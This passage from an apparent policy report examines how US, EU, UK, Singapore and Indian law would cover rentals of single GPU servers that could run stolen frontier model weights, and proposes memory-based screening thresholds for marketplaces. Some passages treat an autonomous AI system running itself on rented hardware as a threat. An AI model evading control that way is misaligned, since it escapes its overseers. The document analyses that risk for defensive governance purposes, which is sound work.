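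The question matters if the law adds many hosts together. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The links can be digital, so the buildings don't have to be close together.

Akash probably doesn't meet that description. Its hosts bid against each other, and each lease is with one host. The network records the lease, but it doesn't move the renter's work to another machine when the first gets busy or keep a copy of the renter's data elsewhere. The shared marketplace helps renters find hosts, but it doesn't make the hosts operate as one facility. The same reasoning applies to separate rentals on Vast.ai.

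Networks that manage the machines centrally come closer to meeting the definition. Chutes decides where its customers' jobs run, and io.net offers clusters built from hardware with different owners. If either also replicated data across sites, BIS could argue that the sites formed a unified whole. Chutes' 600 H200s have a TPP of about 9.5 million, nearly four-fifths of the threshold, before counting its other chips. Chutes could exceed the threshold if customers from the listed countries used almost all of its network.

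The five servers in the test case might run as one system, but the renter would have linked them. The definition seems to concern how facilities are networked, and a host may not know that its customer has rented elsewhere. Even if BIS counted the five servers together, they would reach at most 20 percent of the threshold with B300s.

If a network counted as linked data centres, it would still be unclear who had to apply for the licence. BIS names the owner, the operator or another party making the transfer. On a decentralized network, each host owns its machine and knows only its own customers, while the software that could add up the total may not be run by any company. A marketplace company might have the total but own no chips. Morrison Foerster calls the threshold and the method of adding up sites key issues for public comment, open until 19 January 2027.

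### Renters the rule doesn't cover

The rule defines covered customers as companies or other entities with headquarters. An individual has no headquarters, so a Chinese citizen renting in their own name seems to fall outside the definition. If that person were acting for a Chinese company, the rule's reference to "indirect" access could cover the rental, but only above the threshold and only if the host or its supplier had reason to know.

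A criminal group based outside the listed countries could rent any quantity without triggering the rule. An AI system running itself without permission has no headquarters, so the rule would not apply to it unless it hid behind a company that has one. Of the three users considered earlier, the rule fits only a state programme, and only if it rents on a large scale through its own country's companies. One thousand agents using the middle model would need about 125 B200 servers, three times the threshold. The rule could cover those servers in a single data centre, but they might not count towards one total if they were spread over unrelated hosts.

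### Other controls on the chips

Some US rules do apply to a single server, but only when someone buys it. The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with no minimum quantity. Buyers with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. A local host in Singapore who wants one H200 server may therefore have to wait for its supplier to get a licence, and the supplier will probably ask what the server is for. Once the server has arrived, a small rental to a stranger doesn't require another licence.

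A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) sets an explicit know-your-customer condition for some of the chips the US allows into China. The company receiving the chips must use "rigorous" procedures to prevent unauthorised parties from using them remotely. BIS can therefore tie customer screening to the sale of a chip and have it continue during later rentals. But the condition covers only chips sold under those licences, and it is meant to exclude parties that export law already bars, which would not include an unknown thief.

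Hosts that already have chips face a different uncertainty. In guidance of 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) confirmed that companies with headquarters or parents in the listed countries still need licences for advanced chips, even though it was not enforcing other parts of the old rules. It also told "bona fide" data centre operators that they didn't have to stop using their chips. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* notes that BIS doesn't define a bona fide operator, and advises operators to recheck their duties whenever they take on new clients. A large company can pay a lawyer to do this, but someone renting out one server probably wouldn't know the guidance existed.

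Baker McKenzie also refers operators to a May 2025 BIS policy statement on when using chips to train AI models for certain military or weapons purposes might require a licence. Someone running a finished model isn't training it, so the statement doesn't fit the test case well.

### After the control on model weights

For a time, US regulations had a category for stolen frontier weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) placed model weights under export control, as classification 4E091, if training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and the developer had not published the weights. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and the November 2026 rule formally removed the classification.

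Taking model weights off the export control list made little difference to thieves, who would hardly have applied for an export licence. The bigger loss may be a potential duty on hosts. US export law forbids people to store, service or use an item they know was exported illegally. If weights were still on the list, a host who discovered that a customer was running an illegally exported model would have a clear legal reason to stop. Now the host has that reason only if the export broke another rule, for example because the weights went to an embargoed country or a listed company.

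BIS can still control particular models by sending individual companies "is-informed" letters, a power mentioned in Morgan Lewis' *Red Flags Rising Episode on Chip Exports to Global Data Centers* (2026). These letters tell the recipient that a specific export needs a licence. A letter could stop a developer from sending its weights abroad, but it would not bind a thief or host who never received one.

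Criminal law still covers the theft itself. US law punishes people who break into computers, steal trade secrets, or knowingly receive stolen ones. A host who learned what was on the machine and continued the rental for profit could be at risk of prosecution, but one who didn't know would not be. These laws don't require hosts to check what is on their machines.

### The Remote Access Security Act

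The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access directly, without tying its rules to the movement of a chip. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, the bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee and could substantially expand both export law and the compliance work of companies that use the cloud. The Senate does not appear to have passed it by early December 2026.

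The November rule did part of what the bill would do. Under the bill, though, BIS's authority over access could also extend to a server that has never left the United States, and BIS would no longer need to find a shipment or transfer to regulate. BIS could also set a much lower threshold, or none. But the bill only gives BIS the power to regulate, so no host would have to identify a renter until BIS wrote a rule requiring it.

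The Senate's text is narrower than the House's, and IAPS has criticised the bill's definition of cloud computing. Such definitions can determine whether a law covers small hosts. The US standards agency NIST, for example, describes a cloud as a shared pool of hardware that customers can quickly scale up or down. That fits Amazon or a large neocloud, but not a person who rents out one whole server for a month. A law with a similar definition could cover the large providers and miss many of the hosts in the test case.

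### What became of the 2024 identification proposal

The United States came closer to requiring screening in January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies identify their foreign customers. The idea began with an executive order President Trump signed in January 2021 in response to foreign hackers' use of rented US servers. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 added a requirement to report foreign customers who trained large models.

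The proposal would have required every US provider of "infrastructure as a service" to run a customer identification programme. Infrastructure as a service meant any service that supplied processing, storage or other basic computing resources on which customers could run software of their choice. Providers would have had to collect each customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, and verify the identity of foreign customers and the owners behind them. They would also have had to make sure that foreign resellers of their services did the same.

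This would have covered much of the test case. Vast.ai sells computing resources on which customers run their own software, and the identification duty had no minimum size. A US host with even one machine could also have counted as a provider if it rented directly to customers. Foreign hosts were covered only if they resold a US provider's service. A network with no company in charge would have been hard to fit into the definition of a provider. US customers could have avoided the full check, but only after the provider established that they were American.

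The separate reporting duty would have missed a stolen model because it applied to training. A thief running finished weights would have appeared in the records only as a customer with a name and an address, though that is still more than many of these companies collect now.

Commerce took comments until April 2024 but doesn't appear to have issued a final rule. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. The 2021 order remained in place, so Commerce may still have the authority to require identification. Egan and Heim observed in 2023 that US cloud providers had no general duty to verify their customers' identities, and that still appears to be true.

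### Sanctions

Sanctions apply to rentals of any size, even one for $32. US companies and individuals may not provide services to people on the Treasury Department's sanctions list, to companies those people own at least half of, or, with some exceptions, to customers in heavily sanctioned countries such as Iran and North Korea. The Treasury can impose a civil penalty even on a company that didn't know its customer was under sanctions.

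This gives US marketplaces a reason to screen but doesn't specify how. In 2021 BitPay, a US company that processes cryptocurrency payments for merchants, paid about $507,000 to settle a sanctions case similar to what these marketplaces face. It had checked the merchants against sanctions lists but had not used the location data it held on the merchants' customers, and people in sanctioned places made purchases worth about $129,000. A GPU marketplace that examines its hosts carefully but ignores where its renters log in could be making the same mistake.

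Sanctions screening checks for particular names and places. A criminal with a clean record in a country not under sanctions would pass, and so would anyone using a name that is not on the list. A marketplace that sees no warning signs may accept an email address and a card number, because the law doesn't require it to inspect an identity document. On Akash, anyone can use the public record to compare a renter's wallet with those on the Treasury's list, but a new wallet would not be on that list.

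A sanctioned state programme is the most exposed to these rules, but it would probably rent through an intermediary. The criminal group and the AI system may not be on any list.

### Duties outside the United States

The European Union mainly regulates the security of cloud companies' own systems. Its NIS2 directive defines cloud services to include computing resources spread over several locations, which could describe a GPU marketplace. It requires cloud companies to manage cyber risks and report serious incidents, but generally exempts those with fewer than 50 employees and low turnover. It also requires companies that register internet domain names to collect and verify their customers' details, but doesn't require this of cloud companies.

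Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, makes larger online marketplaces identify the traders who sell to consumers through them. On a GPU marketplace, these traders are the hosts. Under the act, hosting companies also have no general duty to monitor what their customers store. The EU's AI Act regulates those who develop, sell and use AI systems, but it doesn't make hardware owners check who rents from them.

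EU sanctions are more direct. Since late 2025, they have prohibited EU companies from providing high-performance computing services to the Russian government and to companies established in Russia. That could apply to a single GPU server. But as in the United States, the prohibition depends on who the customer is, so it doesn't cover a renter from somewhere else.

The United Kingdom has similar security rules for cloud companies, with an exemption for small ones. A bill introduced in November 2025 would extend them to data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt. An eight-GPU H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so reaching that size would take roughly 100 servers, not far from the US threshold. These rules also concern the provider's security, and none requires it to verify renters. UK sanctions apply to small transactions, and the government can fine a company that breaches them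 unknowingly.

Singapore published guidelines for cloud companies and data centres in February 2025, but they are voluntary and concern security and reliability. Its cybersecurity law imposes duties on major providers that the regulator designates. In 2025, prosecutors charged three men in the chip trade with fraud, alleging that they misled suppliers about where servers would end up. The same approach might work against a renter who lied to a host, but only after someone discovered the lie.

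India has gone furthest among the countries considered here. In 2022, its cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, ordered data centres, cloud companies and providers of virtual servers to record their customers' validated names, addresses and contact numbers. They must also record the ownership of corporate customers and the purpose of the rental, and keep these records for at least five years. The order has no minimum rental size, so a cloud company serving the test-case renter from India would probably have to comply. It is less clear whether it applies to someone renting out one machine at home. The order also covered VPN companies, several of which responded by removing their servers from India.

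The table shows how each law or proposal applies to the test case.

| Law or proposal | Machine | Host | Marketplace or network | This renter | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US remote-access rule, November 2026 | Advanced chips abroad | Only above 12,000,000 TPP | Unclear, even if its sites count as linked | Only companies from embargoed countries or Macau | One server is 1–4% of the threshold |
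| US chip licences for five countries | Any quantity of advanced chips | When it acquires chips | No | No | No check on later small rentals |
| US conditions on chips licensed for China | Only those chips | Must screen remote users | No | Only if already barred | Doesn't apply to other hosts |
| US control on model weights | No | No | No | No longer applies | Removed in November 2026 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Possibly, including in the US | Depends on a later rule | Depends on a later rule | Depends on a later rule | Not law |
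| US identification proposal, 2024 | Any size | US providers and their foreign resellers | US companies | Foreign customers | No final rule |
| US sanctions | Any size | US persons | US companies | Only if under sanctions or in a sanctioned place | No general duty to verify identity |
| EU law | Any size under sanctions | Mostly larger companies | Must identify hosts in some cases | Only if under sanctions or covered by the Russia ban | No general duty to identify renters |
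| UK law | Any size under sanctions | Mostly larger companies | Larger companies | Only if under sanctions | No general duty to identify renters |
| Singapore law | No rental-size rule | Major designated providers | Major designated providers | Possibly, through fraud law | Guidelines are voluntary |
| India's 2022 order | Any size | Data centres and cloud companies; home hosts unclear | Probably | Yes, if the provider is covered | Other countries' hosts can remain outside it |

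## Choosing who must screen, and above what size

Of the countries considered so far, only India clearly requires cloud companies to identify customers who rent a single GPU server. A government elsewhere that wants a similar rule must decide who checks customers and how large a rental must be to require a check. These choices affect each other because a low threshold covers many small rentals, and only some of the parties can check customers in large numbers.

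### Who could do the checking

The host of a rented machine can always refuse a renter or switch the machine off, but on Vast.ai or Akash the host knows almost nothing about who the renter is. A duty on hosts to screen renters would require each host to collect identity documents from strangers, judge whether they were genuine and store them safely. Someone with one server would face nearly the same set-up cost as a firm with fifty, and a renter who used five hosts would have to send a passport to all five. Many hosts would never learn that the duty existed, and no regulator could visit them all. The January 2026 US rule in the Federal Register requires hardware owners to screen remote users, but it covers only owners who receive chips under a particular licence, so the government already knows who those owners are.

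A marketplace company is in a much better position to screen customers. It has each customer's account and payment reference, and it knows which machines the customer has rented through it and for how long. It can refuse to sell credit, block a rental above a certain size or end one that has started. It also needs to check each customer just once, however many hosts the customer uses, which spreads the cost. Vast.ai could adapt the procedure it already uses to vet data centres.

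A duty on marketplaces to screen customers could still fail. A marketplace sees only its own rentals, and its customer may sublet the server to someone else, which is why Egan and Heim suggested that providers look into subletting. A marketplace also earns money from every customer it accepts, so it has a reason to check carelessly. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) distinguish enforcement, such as identity checks at the time of sale, from verification, such as later audits of usage logs. They argue that enforcement without verification invites covert evasion. A marketplace duty would therefore need an auditor who could compare the company's billing records with its customer files.

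The operator of a network's website or matching service may know as much as a marketplace does, or far less. The companies behind io.net and Chutes bill customers or assign their jobs to machines, so they could carry the same screening duty as Vast.ai at a similar cost. The website Akash Console takes card payments and could refuse to place an order. But renters can also order from Akash's hosts without the website, so a duty on the site alone would cover only the customers who choose to use it.

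Payment companies know the most about who is paying but the least about what the money buys. A card processor might see a customer spend $23,000 on marketplace credit in a month, but it couldn't tell whether the money rented an eight-GPU H200 server nonstop or a large number of gaming cards. A cryptocurrency exchange has usually identified the person who buys coins from it, but it can't tell that the coins later paid for GPUs. Screening would add little to these companies' costs because financial law already requires them to identify customers. They can also block a payment, but they couldn't apply a limit based on rental size, and the payer may not be the person using the GPUs.

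They could, however, pressure marketplaces. In 2021 Mastercard began requiring adult websites to verify the age and identity of people who upload or appear in their content. A card network could set a similar condition for companies that rent out large GPU servers.

The main duty to screen renters fits best with whoever accepts the renter's order and can stop the machine from starting. On Vast.ai that is the marketplace company, on io.net it is the operator, and at a small provider like Hot Aisle it is the provider itself. Hosts could have a narrower duty to refuse any rental above the size limit unless one of these companies had screened the renter. Software with no operator remains a separate problem.

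### Egan and Heim's scheme

Egan and Heim made the most detailed proposal for screening computing customers, adapting the rules banks use to screen theirs. They suggested screening customers once their total computing passes the amount used to train models like GPT-4.

Above the threshold, the provider would have to collect a company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, directors and tax number. It would also need each beneficial owner's name, birth date, nationality, home address and identity number. US rules at the time defined a beneficial owner as someone who exercises substantial control over a company or owns at least 25 percent of it. The provider would check these details against government registries, ask in general terms what the computing was for, and record whom it accepted and refused.

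It would also have to report customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government. The profile might include companies that were on sanctions or export-control lists, had strong links to a country of concern, or had unclear funding. Another warning sign would be a request for far more computing power than developers normally use for the most advanced models.

Providers could calculate the maximum number of operations a customer had run from the hours billed for each type of chip, without looking at the customer's data or software. Heim and Egan (2023) supported a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a follow-up submission to the US government. They wanted warnings when a customer reached 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and an end to access if the customer crossed it without passing the check.

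They calculated that reaching 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 60 days would take at least 48,000 H100s, assuming the chips ran at 40 percent of their top speed, and would cost at least $350 million. That is 2.88 million GPU-days of work. One server with eight H100s would need:

2,880,000 ÷ 8 = 360,000 days ≈ 986 years

Even if all 20,000 data-centre GPUs in the high estimate of the scattered market's capacity worked for one customer, they would need 144 days to reach a training threshold. Such a threshold therefore exempts small providers. Egan and Heim intended this. They expected customers to fall either far below or well above the threshold, and wanted the cost of compliance to fall on companies that could afford it.

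The exemption for small providers makes sense for training, because they can't supply enough computing to produce a frontier model. But a provider with a single H200 server can hold a complete copy of a stolen model with 1 trillion parameters, so the exemption doesn't work for stolen models. The warnings wouldn't help either, because a customer renting that server would take almost five centuries to reach the 50 percent mark.

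Proposals that extend training thresholds to inference have the same difficulty. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests that cloud companies report customers who use more computing to run a model than its developer used to train it. If training took 10<sup>26</sup> operations, one H100 server would again need about a thousand years to reach that total, and the host wouldn't know which model was running. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) recommends counting unusually heavy inference towards a developer's training threshold. That would make it harder for developers to avoid regulation, but a thief's use of a finished model would still fall far below the threshold.

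Egan and Heim also suggested a broader version, in which all customers of US cloud companies would go through a light identity check and only the largest would face the full investigation. They saw the 2021 US order on identifying foreign cloud customers as a possible basis for the light check. For stolen models, the light check matters more than the full investigation.

### Anonymous use up to a limit

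In 2024, Kembery proposed a threshold for decentralized networks. People could open an account and use a certain amount of computing anonymously, but beyond that they would have to give personal information or say what they were using the computing for. Authorities might shut down networks that refused to apply such a limit or keep it up to date, much as they shut down online drug markets.

The proposal depended on how risky the networks turned out to be. Kembery thought the networks of the time might not add any real risk, and wrote that if research confirmed this, governments should protect them from over-regulation. But if dangerous uses needed only a little computing, even a tiered system might be too weak. The capacity estimates put today's market between these cases. Most suitable servers are rented out, and those free on a typical day could probably hold tens of copies of a 1-trillion-parameter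 model but only a handful of a 3-trillion-parameter one.

Kembery argued that the limit should depend on the answers to five questions. Most of them are still open.

| Question | What the evidence shows so far |
|---|---|
| Who uses these networks, and do some users come to get around national restrictions? | Mostly unanswered. Akash's public record shows wallets but not their owners. Reports of Chinese companies renting chips abroad mainly concern large cloud contracts |
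| What do they use the hardware for? | Partly answered. Vast.ai offers templates for running very large models, miners took most of its cheaper idle GPUs in May 2026, and Aethir has gaming customers. Nobody has published a full breakdown |
| How much do they value anonymity, compared with low prices and short contracts? | Partly answered. Akash Network says many customers care more about convenience, and io.net says 95 percent of users pay in dollars or a dollar-linked coin, which can still be anonymous |
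| Which kind of privacy do they want: would they give their name but not their purpose, or the reverse? | Unanswered |
| How good are their reasons for wanting it? | Partly a question of values, which data alone can't settle |

The companies could answer much of this from their own records. A regulator could ask each marketplace how many customers rented a whole server in the past year, how many of those had already paid by card, and how many logged in from countries under sanctions. The marketplaces could answer without naming any customers. A marketplace could also require identification for a few types of machine and publish how many customers left.

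The fourth question matters most for designing a rule. Kembery's proposal would let users choose between giving personal information and stating their purpose. Stating a purpose is nearly useless against stolen models, because a thief would claim to be running an open-weight model and a host who cannot see inside the rental could not tell the difference. A verified name at least gives investigators a lead, so the rule should require identification above the limit and leave the purpose optional.

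### Setting the limit at one server or ten

A limit can apply to the total work a customer does over time or to the capacity a customer has at any moment. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) draws this distinction and links total work to training thresholds. Running a model depends on capacity, since the rented hardware must be able to hold a copy of the model.

The simplest limit would be eight GPUs at once, but that would miss some usable rentals. Five H200s, four B200s or three B300s have enough memory for a model with 1 trillion parameters at 4 bits per weight. A limit in total processing performance has a similar flaw, because the H200 has the same computing power as the H100 but 76 percent more memory. The limit should therefore be in gigabytes of GPU memory. Eight H100s have 640 GB, so a one-server limit would be:

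8 × 80 GB = 640 GB of GPU memory at one site

Any group of H100s, H200s, B200s or B300s that can hold the smallest model with the 20 percent allowance reaches this limit. The largest group of each chip that can't hold it has between 540 and 576 GB. A ten-server limit would be 6,400 GB. The table applies both to copies of a stolen model and to some ordinary customers.

| Rental | GPU memory | Over the one-server limit? | Over the ten-server limit? |
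|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of a 1-trillion model on one H200 server | 1,128 GB | Yes | No |
| One copy of a 3-trillion model on one B300 server | 2,304 GB | Yes | No |
| One copy of a 3-trillion model on two B200 servers | 2,880 GB | Yes | No |
| One copy of a 10-trillion model on five B200 servers | 7,200 GB | Yes | Yes |
| 1,000 agents using a 3-trillion model on 125 B200 servers | 180,000 GB | Yes | Yes |
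| Hobbyist with one gaming card | 24 GB | No | No |
| Student adapting a small model on two H100s | 160 GB | No | No |
| Researcher testing the open model Kimi K2.6 on one H200 server | 1,128 GB | Yes | No |
| Start-up serving the open model Kimi K3 on two B300 servers | 4,608 GB | Yes | No |
| Company training a model on 64 H100s | 5,120 GB | Yes | No |
| Company training a model on 128 H100s | 10,240 GB | Yes | Yes |

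The ten-server limit would exempt nearly all small firms and academics from screening, but it would also miss a single copy of the 3-trillion-parameter model, which is the best guess for a current frontier model. A criminal group could stay below the limit while running 50 to 150 agents with the smallest model on five H200 servers. The limit would mainly affect a state programme, which could run the model elsewhere, and an AI system that had already spread to several servers.

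The one-server limit would cover every running copy in the three size scenarios. It would also cover honest people who run large open-weight models, whose records would look the same as a thief's. The check can only ensure that each renter has a verified name, which may discourage some thieves.

The one-server limit has gaps too. Someone could compress a 1-trillion-parameter model to 2 bits per weight and fit it into about 250 GB, with a serious loss of quality. A dangerous model might also have far fewer than a trillion parameters. And gaming cards in one building could total 640 GB even if each machine had much less, so the limit has to apply to everything a customer rents at the same site.

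Exempting short rentals from screening would help researchers who need a big server for an afternoon, but the time limit would have to be very short. In 24 hours, one H200 server running 10 to 30 agents could do 240 to 720 hours of work, and a criminal could get another day without screening by opening a new account. A limit of an hour or two would be safer, since downloading a model takes up part of that time.

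Whatever the limit, the check has to come before the rental starts. Heim and Egan note that renting more than 512 AI chips usually involves negotiating with the provider, which leaves time to investigate the customer. A marketplace customer can rent a whole server with one click, so the company can't watch their use rise toward the limit and send a warning before they reach it.

### Adding up rentals across companies

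People split up transactions when they know the limit. US banks have to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and Egan and Heim describe how customers responded by spreading their money over several accounts or days. Congress made this practice, called structuring, a crime. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a renter could do the same with servers. A renter refused by one provider can spread the work over others, and each provider's records cover only its own machines.

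Splitting rentals across marketplaces is much less useful for avoiding a one-server limit than a ten-server limit. Under a ten-server limit, a customer could rent five H200 servers from each of four marketplaces and run 20 copies of the smallest model without reaching the limit at any of them. Under a one-server limit, a customer could still spread a copy over distant machines, but it would produce only about one token per second. Running it at normal speed takes at least 640 GB of GPU memory in one place, and the company that provides it must screen the customer. A one-server limit can therefore work for individual copies even if companies share no information, as long as each company adds up a customer's rentals at the same site.

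Companies would still have to share data to find out how many copies one customer was running, or whether another company had turned the customer away. Each would need to provide a verified customer identifier, such as a company registration number or a code derived from an identity document, along with the amount of GPU memory rented, its location, and the start and end times.

Heim and Egan suggest that companies find the customers they share through a technique called private set intersection. In one version, each company scrambles its customers' identifiers with a secret key and passes them to the other, which scrambles them again with its own key. An identifier on both lists ends up as the same code, so the companies can match it without learning who the other customers are. They could then add up each shared customer's rentals.

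The method works only for customers whose identity somebody has already established. A customer who anonymously rents nine servers from each of two companies stays under the ten-server limit at both and gives neither an identifier to match. To add up rentals reliably, companies would have to identify people well below the limit, which removes much of the reason for setting it so high. A payment card or wallet can serve as a rough substitute for a verified identity, but a customer may have several.

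Reports could also arrive too late. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that providers report each customer's total use to the US government twice a year, and says an information-sharing platform would probably be needed to stop customers from spreading work over several providers. Twice-yearly reports might reveal a long training project, but a fraud campaign could be over in days, so a system for stolen models would need daily updates, at least for customers above the limit.

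Companies worry that sharing customer information could breach competition law. According to Egan and Heim, US authorities have said that a well-designed scheme for sharing cybersecurity threats is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and similar guidance could cover GPU rentals. Sending the data only to the government would also reduce the risk. Clear permission matters because uncertainty alone can stop companies from sharing. GCFFC's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026), a report on the findings of an anti-crime coalition's annual summit, says that banks hold back intelligence they believe they can't pass on, although the law often allows more than they assume. It describes a better approach in Hong Kong and Singapore, where bank staff and police work side by side in anti-scam centres and can stop money before it leaves.

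### What happened with cryptocurrency firms

Governments have already tried to extend bank-style screening to cryptocurrency, a business with many small companies, anonymous customers and networks that supposedly have no operator. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 set up in 1989, writes the international standards against money laundering. It extended them to cryptocurrency firms in 2018 and 2019.

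The standards apply to "virtual asset service providers", which are businesses that exchange, transfer or look after cryptocurrency for other people, or that provide financial services for the sale of a new coin. The test is what a business does for its customers, regardless of the technology it uses or what it calls itself. A similar test for GPUs could cover any business that, for other people, accepts orders for computing capacity, assigns machines or controls access to them. It would cover both Vast.ai and io.net, although only one of them calls itself decentralized.

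The cryptocurrency rules also leave some activity out. People who keep coins in their own wallets don't count as providers, and no firm checks them when they trade directly with each other. Developers who only write software are generally excluded too. FATF's 2021 guidance says a decentralized finance (DeFi) program is not itself a provider, but people who control it or have enough influence over it may be. A similar rule for GPU networks would focus on whoever sets a network's fees, runs its website or can change how it works, rather than on the software.

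FATF also has a "travel rule", which requires a firm sending cryptocurrency to give the receiving firm the names of the sender and recipient. Countries may apply lighter requirements to transfers below $1,000. The rule is a precedent for both a low threshold and compulsory data sharing between competitors.

A July 2026 FATF report found that 83 percent of the jurisdictions it surveyed had passed travel-rule laws but that implementation was uneven, according to ANI's *FATF: Criminals Exploit Virtual Asset Regulation Gaps* (2026). 蕃新聞's *FATF啟動虛擬資產重點審查 2027年6月起公布結果、灰名單減至18國* (2026), an article on a Taiwanese news site, adds that the report found clear gaps in how countries license and register cryptocurrency firms. In October, FATF decided to review enforcement in the jurisdictions where cryptocurrency activity matters most. The first results are due in June 2027, about eight years after FATF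 extended its standards to cryptocurrency.

Anti-money-laundering rules have been particularly weak at the boundary around decentralized services. PYMNTS's *FATF Warns ‘DeFi’ Label Is Leaving Centralized Platforms Outside AML Rules* (2026) reports FATF's concern that centralized platforms were avoiding the rules by calling themselves DeFi. Times of Oman's *FATF flags rising misuse of decentralised finance by criminals* (2026) lists fraudsters, ransomware operators and professional money launderers among those exploiting decentralized finance. A GPU rule that exempted "decentralized networks" by name would probably encourage companies to call themselves decentralized.

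Banking is an earlier example of why enforcement matters. Egan and Heim recount that between 1972 and 1985, US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting duties, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985, but customers also became more evasive.

In some ways GPU rentals should be easier to supervise than cryptocurrency, because a B200 server can't be created in seconds like a wallet. The scattered market has an estimated 187 to 2,250 eight-GPU servers, including those already rented out, and each one sits in a particular building and uses a lot of electricity. A regulator could compare a marketplace's customer records with the machines it lists. However, cryptocurrency firms handle the suspicious money themselves, while a GPU marketplace may never see any sign of what its customer is doing, so it would be better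 at keeping records than at detecting thieves.

### Objections

Privacy advocates can object that people shouldn't have to show identity papers to use a computer. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) also cites an argument that customer screening by cloud companies conflicts with other rules, including those on privacy. A clear legal duty to screen would resolve part of the conflict, since EU privacy law, for example, lets companies process personal data when the law requires it. Screening wouldn't involve reading anyone's prompts or files. The marketplace could pay a specialist firm to check documents and store only the result itself, so a break-in at the marketplace wouldn't expose thousands of passports. Below 640 GB, customers could stay as anonymous as they are now.

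That doesn't help a journalist or dissident who has a good reason to run a very large model anonymously. They could still buy hardware or use a smaller model, but both are real sacrifices. The rule would be harder to justify if many people were in this position, and nobody knows how many are.

The cost to researchers and small firms depends on the number of checks. Egan and Heim put the worldwide cost of financial-crime compliance at $274 billion in 2022, but banks check nearly everyone, and compute providers would check far fewer customers. If all 2,250 servers in the high estimate took a new customer every week, companies would do about 117,000 checks a year. At an assumed $50 per check, including staff time, the total would be $5.9 million, or about 1 percent of the roughly $630 million that the servers would earn if they were always busy at $32 an hour. Checks on the large clouds' customers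 would add to that total, though many of those customers have already given their details in a contract.

The cost averages 1 percent, but it would be proportionally much higher for some customers. If the marketplace passed on the $50 cost of a check, someone renting a server for one hour would pay $82 instead of $32. Making each check valid for a year at several marketplaces would solve most of this problem. Universities could also vouch for their staff and students, so that a doctoral student wouldn't have to go through the process alone. Companies with complicated ownership would wait longer and pay more.

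Critics can also say that thieves will use false identities, and AI has made this objection stronger. GCFFC reports that AI is defeating banks' identity checks on new customers. *Beyond Training* rates verified accounts and request tracing as adequate against a low-capability operator who misuses a model, but inadequate against a state, because a state can use its own hardware. A state programme could also set up a real company with real papers. Screening would probably work best against less organised criminals. It would also hinder an AI system acting alone, which would need to forge documents, pass as a live person on camera or persuade a human to sign up for it.

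A false identity isn't free, however, and it may leave evidence. The same photograph, device or payment account can appear under several names, and a company that keeps records can find the other rentals once one is discovered. It is uncertain whether this would prevent many crimes. GCFFC says that banks spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on compliance but that nobody measures how much crime this prevents, so a GPU rule should include a way to measure results from the start. Regulators could send test customers with forged papers and publish how many each company accepted.

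Screening might also strengthen the large clouds. Amazon and Microsoft already have compliance departments, while a marketplace with a few dozen employees would have to build one. Kembery warned more generally that over-regulation could put control of AI in fewer hands. Exempting small companies would steer thieves toward them. Exempting small rentals instead would treat every company alike and still free hosts with gaming cards from the duty. Governments could reduce the remaining disadvantage by paying for a shared verification service and by promising not to punish a company that followed the procedure and was deceived. Without such a promise, a cautious marketplace might refuse every customer from certain countries, leaving them little choice but to use a large cloud or a host that doesn't screen.

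## Making a duty work where hosts are foreign or no one is in charge

A government can enforce a screening duty most easily against a company like Vast.ai, which takes the renter's order and can stop the machine from starting. On a decentralized network there may be no such company, or the people behind the network may deny that there is one. On any network, the host may live in a country whose government doesn't care about the rule.

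### The parts of a network that people control

Most networks that call themselves decentralized still depend on specific people and organizations. A company usually writes much of the software, as Overclock Labs does for Akash. Many networks also have a foundation, a non-profit that holds money for the network and pays developers. Both have addresses, directors and bank accounts, so the country where they are registered can fine them or order them to act.

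A duty could also fall on whoever runs the website where most customers place orders. It would miss customers who order without the site, and if the site's software is open source, anyone can put up a copy elsewhere.

Token holders are harder to identify. On Akash they vote on spending and changes to the network's software, but many are known only by a wallet address. US courts have sometimes treated token holders as a single organisation. In 2023 a federal court in California entered a default judgment against Ooki DAO, a group of token holders who ran a trading service. The court found that the group was an unincorporated association, imposed a penalty of about $643,000 and ordered the website shut. Nobody defended the case, so the ruling is a weak precedent.

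Software updates may be the most useful control point, because they reach the hosts' machines directly. Developers could release a version that blocks any order above the one-server limit of 640 GB unless the renter's wallet has a credential from a screening company. The credential would only need to confirm that the company had verified the wallet's owner, so the owner's name wouldn't appear in the public record. A host could remove the check from its own copy, but that would take some skill and be evidence that the host meant to break the rule.

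The remaining part is code that runs on its own, such as a program that holds a renter's deposit and pays it out. Token holders control that code if they can vote to replace it, but nobody controls it if its developers have permanently given up the power to change it.

### What US courts decided about Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is the main US test of whether the government can act against code of this kind. It is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that pool many users' cryptocurrency and let each user withdraw to a new wallet, so outsiders can't match deposits to withdrawals. The US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022 because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen funds, and six users sued.

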